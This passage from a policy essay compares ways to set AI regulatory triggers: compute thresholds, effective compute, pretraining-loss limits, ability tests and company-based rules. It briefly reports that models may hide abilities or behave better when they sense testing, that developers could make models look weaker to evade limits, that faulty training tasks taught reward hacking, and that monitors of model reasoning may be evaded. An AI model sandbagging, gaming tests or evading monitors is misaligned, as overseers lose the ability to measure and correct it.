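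The results are different if the law is meant to identify the leading developers, meaning those whose runs are within a factor of ten of the largest. The relative threshold is right every year by definition. By year five, the fixed threshold is about 1,000 times too low and a schedule that falls 2.5-fold a year is 100,000 times too low, so both would cover many developers far behind the leaders. The shortcut doesn't change these results unless it changes how much compute the leaders buy.

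#### A shortcut that stays secret

The example favors the yearly review because it assumes that the agency learns of the shortcut immediately. If a company kept the method secret and the agency hadn't noticed it by year five, the threshold under yearly review would still be 25 times too high, compared with ten times under the fixed schedule.

Regulators can look for signs of a secret method. Erben and colleagues propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, and creating emergency procedures for changing a threshold between reviews. They also ask whether regulators could run their own ablation studies, but acknowledge that experiments at the scale of the largest models cost far too much. Smaller experiments could lead regulators to badly underestimate a method whose gain grows with scale.

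A safety margin works even before anyone notices the shortcut. Heim and Koessler suggest lowering a threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements to finished models. With the yearly review, the same margin would reduce the gap just after the shortcut from a factor of 25 to a factor of 2.5. But in years without a shortcut, the threshold would be four times too low, so it would cover models well short of the dangerous ability.

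### Why effective compute has no single correct value

Effective compute does best in the comparison only because the example treats the efficiency factor as known. If efficiency gains depend on scale, the factor changes with the scale at which it is measured.

Suppose an agency finds that a new method needs a tenth of the compute to match a 10^20 FLOP run of the reference method, so it publishes an efficiency factor of 10. Suppose also that the method's true gain doubles with each tenfold increase in the reference run. A developer then uses the new method to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. Under the published factor, the model counts as 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. But the reference method would actually need about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP to match it, so the model should count as about 14 times the threshold.

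To decide whether a model crosses the threshold, the agency needs only the factor for a 10^26 reference run, which is 640 here. Measuring it directly would require using 10^26 FLOP on an outdated method, which nobody has a reason to do. The agency would have to extrapolate from small runs, and slightly different curves would give very different estimates of the factor.

The choice of reference makes an even larger difference, as Gundlach and colleagues stress. A mixture-of-experts model is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so it would reach 10^26 effective FLOP after 5 × 10^25 actual FLOP if the Transformer were the reference. If the reference were an LSTM, their extrapolated gain of 3,360 implies that less than 3 × 10^22 actual FLOP would be enough. A law that used the LSTM as its reference would therefore be more than 1,000 times stricter than one that used the Transformer,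 even if both set the threshold at 10^26 effective FLOP.

A legislature could name one reference method, but it would also have to say what counts as equal performance. Pretraining loss is easy to measure but leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Benchmarks are closer to what regulators care about, though a developer can choose favorable tests or train a model to underperform.

Heim and Koessler add that nobody can measure effective compute before training, and that outsiders would need confidential information to check it. They recommend against using it in regulation for now. AI companies already use it internally to decide when a model in training is due for another safety test, which only requires comparing the model with the company's own earlier ones. Heim and Koessler still consider the measure promising, and think a standard set of benchmarks could eventually make it as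 useful as GDP per person is in economics. California's criteria for revising its definitions currently weigh against effective compute, because they favor rules that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training.

### Is a rough filter good enough?

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds mainly by arguing that a first filter doesn't need to be very accurate if a closer examination follows. Other laws work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. EU law requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, though having that many users doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

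Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar argument about dangers that no current model poses but the next generation might. Regulators would require tests of every model trained with more compute than any existing one, and raise the threshold if those models turned out to be safe. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford more easily than start-ups.

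Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor measure of risk in the first place. Heim and Koessler agree that it is crude, but reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Executive Order 14110 mainly required reports, and the EU's presumption can be rebutted. Because the measure is crude, Heim and Koessler also want light duties for models that merely exceed a compute threshold, and stricter ones only after an evaluation.

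Using the threshold only as a filter addresses over-inclusion much better than under-inclusion, because regulators can release a harmless model at the second stage but can't examine a dangerous one that never reached it. Hooker's objection therefore still becomes stronger as methods improve.

The EU can partly compensate for an outdated threshold because Article 51(1) lets the Commission classify a model below it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's SB 53 excludes models below its compute threshold, and the California Assembly analysis lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill. An outdated threshold is therefore more harmful in California than in the EU, as long as the Commission's small staff notices the models that the threshold misses.

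Recent models have also weakened one premise of the defense. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because the best language models had always come from the largest training runs. But Anthropic says that some of the models with which it advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than Grok 3 used a year earlier. A threshold of 10^26 can now miss a new ability in a leading company's model, as well as old abilities that have spread to smaller developers.

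### When the threshold is a cap

Some advocates of a pause in AI development propose an international agreement to forbid training runs above a certain size. The first-filter defense doesn't apply to such a cap, because no later examination would correct its mistakes. The cap is meant to stop anyone from building models with certain abilities, so it has to keep corresponding to the same level of ability.

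In the five-year example, an unchanged cap of 10^26 FLOP would eventually allow models that would have taken nearly 10^28 FLOP at the start, or nearly 10^29 after the shortcut. Keeping the original limit on ability would mean lowering the cap to about 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 after the shortcut. At 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have to find groups of as few as ten A100 chips running for a year.

International agreements also tend to change slowly. If governments needed three years to measure progress, negotiate a lower cap and put it into force, steady gains alone would make each new cap about 16 times too high on its first day. Governments could agree on a schedule of automatic reductions, but an unexpected shortcut would still leave the cap too high until the next negotiation.

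The main counterargument is that a cap would itself slow algorithmic progress. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and methods that help only in very large runs would be hard to discover if nobody could do such runs. A cap would also stop the growth of scale-dependent gains from known methods, and those gains account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

That evidence suggests a cap would slow the discovery of better methods but not stop it. Gundlach and colleagues studied a period of rapidly growing budgets and didn't test what happens under a cap. A new method could still deliver its full gain at the largest permitted size. Most experiments are also much smaller than the final training run, so a cap on individual runs would leave them legal. Patel and Han, for example, measured the gains from better data in runs no larger than a ten-millionth of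 a 10^26 cap. Developers could also use existing AI models to search for better methods, since a cap on training doesn't restrict their use. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research would slow discovery more, but would be harder to enforce and would affect much harmless work.

If a compute cap slowed efficiency gains from 2.5-fold a year to 1.5-fold, about the rate for small language-model runs, it would be roughly 8 times too high after five years. Without the slowdown, it would be 98 times too high. A tenfold algorithmic shortcut would raise the 8 to nearly 80. So the cap would have to fall over time even if it slowed research this much.

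## Would a trigger other than compute last longer?

A compute threshold becomes outdated because better training methods get more ability from the same compute. A legislature could instead measure the trained model, using its pretraining loss or its performance on tests of dangerous abilities, or regulate companies by their size. All three hold up better than compute when training becomes more efficient, but each has gaps that a compute threshold doesn't.

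The search for alternatives became more pressing in December 2026. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that a company might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no restrictions on its research. Anthropic had just said that most of its 2026 models used less compute than that. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low merely because the company left out the later stages of training. According to a reply to the post, the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

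### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November partly to argue that developers should use loss as a shared safety measure. Under the proposal, leading companies would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

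*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. Its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for the months after February, or in about a year and a half at the earlier rate.

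OpenAI employees soon clarified that this wasn't yet a specific proposal and concerned a voluntary agreement to stop, not a law. But a legislature could use loss the way it now uses compute, by imposing duties on any model whose loss is below a certain value.

Such a rule would adjust automatically to more efficient pretraining. Under a simple scaling law, the compute needed to reach a loss limit L is

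compute needed = (a ÷ (L − floor))^(1/α)

A better method lowers a or raises α, so reaching the same L takes less compute. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP by an old method and one trained with 10^25 FLOP by a method ten times as efficient have the same loss, so the law treats them alike. Nobody has to measure the gain, choose a reference method or extrapolate from small runs. The rule also covers a secret method, provided the developer reports the model's loss honestly. If all progress came from pretraining, a loss limit would stay exactly right in both five-year scenarios used above to compare adjustable compute thresholds.

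Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who makes a similar point. The employee isn't sure loss is the right measure for slowing AI development, but considers it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

The drawback is that regulators would learn about a model later. They can estimate compute from a rental contract before a run starts, but can measure a model's final loss only after pretraining ends. Until then, they would have to rely on the developer's forecast from smaller runs.

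#### Choosing the number

Nobody knows which level of loss corresponds to which danger. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A legislature trying to cover models that could help a novice build a biological weapon would have little basis for choosing a loss threshold of 0.70 over 0.75.

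*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss isn't connected to tests that anyone can act on, loss doesn't capture progress after pretraining, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

The floor determines how much more compute it takes to get from one loss to a lower one. Suppose the exponent α is 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues found for web text. If the floor is zero, going from 0.732 to 0.70 with unchanged methods takes about 1.6 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.6, it takes about 20 times as much. Models could therefore reach two limits that look close together years apart.

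#### Comparing loss across companies

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page of text equally well, and the negative logarithm of the probability each gives to the whole page is 600. If the first company's system splits the page into 700 tokens, its loss per token is 0.86. If the second company's system splits it into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first.

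Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this difference would constrain Anthropic sooner. A simple correction is to divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models the same score.

The companies also test their models on different text, but Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test collection. Developers normally have a reason to train on test questions, but under a loss limit, a company that wants to stay on the permitted side would rather its model did badly. It might leave out training text that resembles the test. Using several kinds of test text would make this harder to hide.

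### Why Anthropic objected

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a flawed basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it could push them toward a riskier way of training.

#### Progress after pretraining

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

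This gap used to be much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of total training compute when the EU AI Act was drafted. Since then, reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation have become major sources of progress.

Ivanov estimates that, for open-weight reasoning models, ability scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%), which gives an idea of how much a loss limit would miss. The estimate comes from a linear equation that predicts a model's score from its release date and its base model's loss. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores.

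If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed at which models' abilities improve. Ivanov considers it far from certain that the result transfers, and the actual slowdown could be smaller or larger. Under a cap, companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to later stages, which would speed those stages up. On the other hand, some open-weight models probably improved at a fixed loss by learning from the output of stronger models, and they would lose that source of improvement if a cap held the strongest models back.

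The balance between stages can also shift back. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws relied on pretraining scale just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before answering. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster. A rule tied to one stage of training can stop tracking overall progress within a year or two, and start tracking it again just as quickly.

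#### Making a model look worse

Developers could raise a model's measured loss without making it less useful. Suppose a model sets aside 10% of its probability for a meaningless token that never appears in real text. The probability of every real token then falls by a tenth, and the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would measure 0.755 and seem to comply with a lower limit of 0.70. The developer could restore the model's full performance just by blocking that token.

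Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

Auditors would spot either trick. According to 机器之心, the methods that worry Kaplan are subtler, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or training the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. A company can have good technical reasons for such choices, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it meant to evade the limit. The company also loses nothing commercially, since customers don't pay for low loss. But it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to look weak on a broad index of abilities.

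Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give models that look suspicious a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives.

#### Pushing developers toward reinforcement learning

Companies that can't lower their loss have a reason to apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller base model. Kaplan considers this riskier. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in how a task awards points can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways nobody wanted. Some recent incidents of misbehavior involved such faulty tasks.

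Kaplan cites four Claude models' scores on an automated audit for misaligned behavior as evidence that stronger pretraining may help. All four went through the same later stages of training. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak. It covers only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. Stronger base models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. Kaplan expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch and thinks that limiting only pretraining would be more dangerous.

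This objection applies mainly to a cap. If a company only had to report and test a model with a low loss, it would have less reason to redesign its training.

#### Progress that waits behind the limit

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to another problem in Anthropic's reply. Companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused discoveries an overhang. If the limit ended or a company broke it, the next model could use all of them at once. A developer outside the agreement could also get the discoveries through theft or a leak.

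A loss cap could therefore turn steady gains into a sudden jump of the kind regulators find hardest to handle. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because a delay has value even if some of the progress arrives later. They would favor it much more if it also limited research on pretraining methods. Many other ways of slowing AI have a similar problem. For example, companies required to move chips away from AI research could later move them back.

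#### What Anthropic proposed instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements:

- a broad score of the finished model's abilities, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can escape monitoring
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans are still involved

Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Companies might also have to wait a set number of days after training a new leading model before using it for AI research.

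A broad ability score avoids the main weakness of loss because it reflects every stage of training, but it has no natural unit. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. This hardly matters for a fixed threshold, which only has to separate higher scores from lower ones, but it is a serious problem for a rule such as "no more than ten points a year", because the meaning of ten points depends on the statistical model behind the index.

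### Tests of dangerous abilities

If lawmakers are worried about a particular danger, the most direct trigger is a test for it. A model that can guide a novice through building a weapon fails the test whether its training took 10^27 FLOP or 10^23. Improvements in training methods, even sudden ones, therefore don't change what the rule covers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one way to run such a test. Novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. Some developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

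These trials need many people. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% with it, researchers need about 200 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the model raises success only to 15%, they need nearly 700 in each group. Automated question sets are much cheaper, but they test whether a model can answer questions about a procedure, not whether it can help someone carry it out.

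An ability test also comes late, because the developer has already trained the model and someone may have stolen or misused it before the results are in. Only one kind of algorithmic progress can make the test outdated, which is users finding better ways to run the same model, such as connecting it to other software or letting it reason for longer. If the model runs on a company's servers, regulators can repeat the test and require new safeguards, but if the developer has released the weights, a second test can only reveal the danger.

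An even bigger problem is that a model might behave well or hide an ability because it suspects it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as loss falls further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Ability tests therefore still target the right thing, but their results may become less reliable as models improve. With compute, the measurement stays accurate while the level of ability that a given amount implies changes.

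Regulators using an ability trigger also need a simpler rule for choosing which models to test. Testing every model would be far too expensive, and a developer that nobody has heard of won't volunteer.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Gains in efficiency barely affect the $500 million revenue test in California's and New York's laws, because a new training method doesn't change last year's revenue. Revenue is also easy to check, because companies already keep accounts.

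But revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building, because a well-funded laboratory can spend billions on research before it sells anything. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier companies instead of their individual models, using a trigger such as total spending on AI research and development. That trigger would cover a laboratory without customers. Regulating the whole company also suits duties that aren't tied to one model, such as preventing theft of its secrets or controlling how staff use unreleased models.

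An algorithmic speedup affects a company's research spending less than it affects the compute in one training run, because most research spending goes into experiments rather than final runs. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research, of which $100 million goes to final runs. A method that makes those runs ten times cheaper saves $90 million, which cuts research spending by only 9%. The company would probably put the savings into more research anyway.

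But a small company that copies the method needs none of that research. If the original run cost $100 million, the copy costs $10 million in compute, and the copier might spend another few million on staff. A spending threshold of several hundred million dollars would miss it. The threshold would also miss a small company that discovers a large shortcut itself. The cost of experiments makes such a discovery unlikely for now, but AI systems that help with research could make it more likely.

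A company-based rule therefore suits a law meant to identify the leading developers. It doesn't work well for a law meant to cover a dangerous ability wherever it appears, because the ability spreads to companies of every size. The rule would also need updating, mainly because budgets grow. If industry spending doubled every year, a fixed dollar threshold that first covered a few leaders would cover many ordinary companies within several years. Legislators could avoid this by indexing the threshold to total industry spending.

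### Combining triggers

How a law combines two triggers matters as much as which triggers it uses. If a model or company has to meet both conditions, the law misses it when either measure fails. California's strictest duties apply only to companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so the revenue test doesn't make up for an outdated compute threshold. If meeting either condition is enough, one measure can catch what the other misses, but the law also covers more harmless models.

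According to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. Small companies would remain exempt, which partly answers Sacks's complaint about covering most of Silicon Valley. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls 2.5-fold a year, a threshold ten times lower lasts only about two and a half years longer.

#### A low threshold, then a test

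A legislature could require developers to notify an agency about every training run above 10^24 FLOP and use test results to decide which models face heavier duties. A run of that size costs a few million dollars on 2025 hardware, so the rule would still spare most universities and small firms. Notification takes little enough effort to make a wide margin acceptable, much as a longer encryption key adds a large margin of security for little extra computation.

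If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP at first and the compute needed falls 2.5-fold a year, training runs that produce the ability would stay above a notification threshold of 10^24 FLOP for five years. If a tenfold shortcut arrived in year three, they would immediately fall below the threshold. The legislature would still have to lower the threshold from time to time, but it would have longer to do so than if the threshold were 10^26.

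The tests would also have to be done in stages. If developers reported 200 models in a year, a trial with 400 novices for each would require 80,000 people. Officials could run automated tests on all 200 and save the trials for the few that did well.

Notifications could also help officials detect secret shortcuts if developers had to report both compute and loss on a shared test. If one company used 10^25 FLOP to reach a loss that took others 10^26, officials would know that it had found a tenfold gain in pretraining, even if it never explained the method. A company could hide the gain by inflating its loss, so officials would also have to compare its models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

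#### Compute or ability, whichever comes first

A law could also apply its duties to any model that either exceeds a compute threshold or fails an ability test. The compute threshold would identify the largest training runs early, and the test would cover efficient models below the threshold. The EU comes close to this design because the Commission can designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

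The weak point is finding the small models. An agency can buy access to any public model and test it without the developer's help. It could start with models that score unusually well for their size. But this testing would often happen only after release, which is too late if anyone can download the weights. A low notification threshold partly solves this by requiring developers to report such models earlier.

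The table compares the designs for a law meant to cover a fixed dangerous ability. "Rising budgets" means companies spend more on training without any change in methods.

| Design | Steady efficiency gains | Sudden shortcut | Rising budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Misses more models every year | Misses many more at once | Covers more models |
| Compute threshold, reviewed yearly | Stays about a year behind | Wrong until officials discover it and revise | Covers more models |
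| Compute threshold on a fixed schedule | Accurate if the assumed rate is right | Stays wrong | Covers more models |
| Tenth of the largest run | Misses more models every year | Misses many more at once | Rises, so it misses more models |
| Effective compute | Accurate if the efficiency factor is current | Wrong until someone measures the new method | Covers more models |
| Pretraining loss | Absorbs gains in pretraining but not in later stages | Absorbs it only if it improves pretraining | Covers more models, unless the money goes to later stages |
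| Ability tests | Unaffected | Unaffected, if someone tests the model | More models to test |
| Company revenue | Keeps the leaders but misses small copiers | Misses a small company that has it | Little direct effect |
| Company research spending | Keeps the leaders but misses small copiers | Misses a small company that has it | Covers more companies |
| Low compute threshold, then tests | Accurate until dangerous runs fall below the threshold | Accurate if the margin is large enough | More notifications and tests |
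| Compute or ability, whichever comes first | Tests can catch what the compute threshold misses | Tests can catch it, if officials find the model | Covers more models |

Under most of the designs, rising budgets push more models over the threshold, so the agency needs more staff. The rule doesn't become less accurate, because a model that crosses a correctly set threshold has the ability the law is concerned with. The EU's small evaluation unit would struggle to test 200 models a year even with automated tools, so a law that relies on tests also has to fund them.
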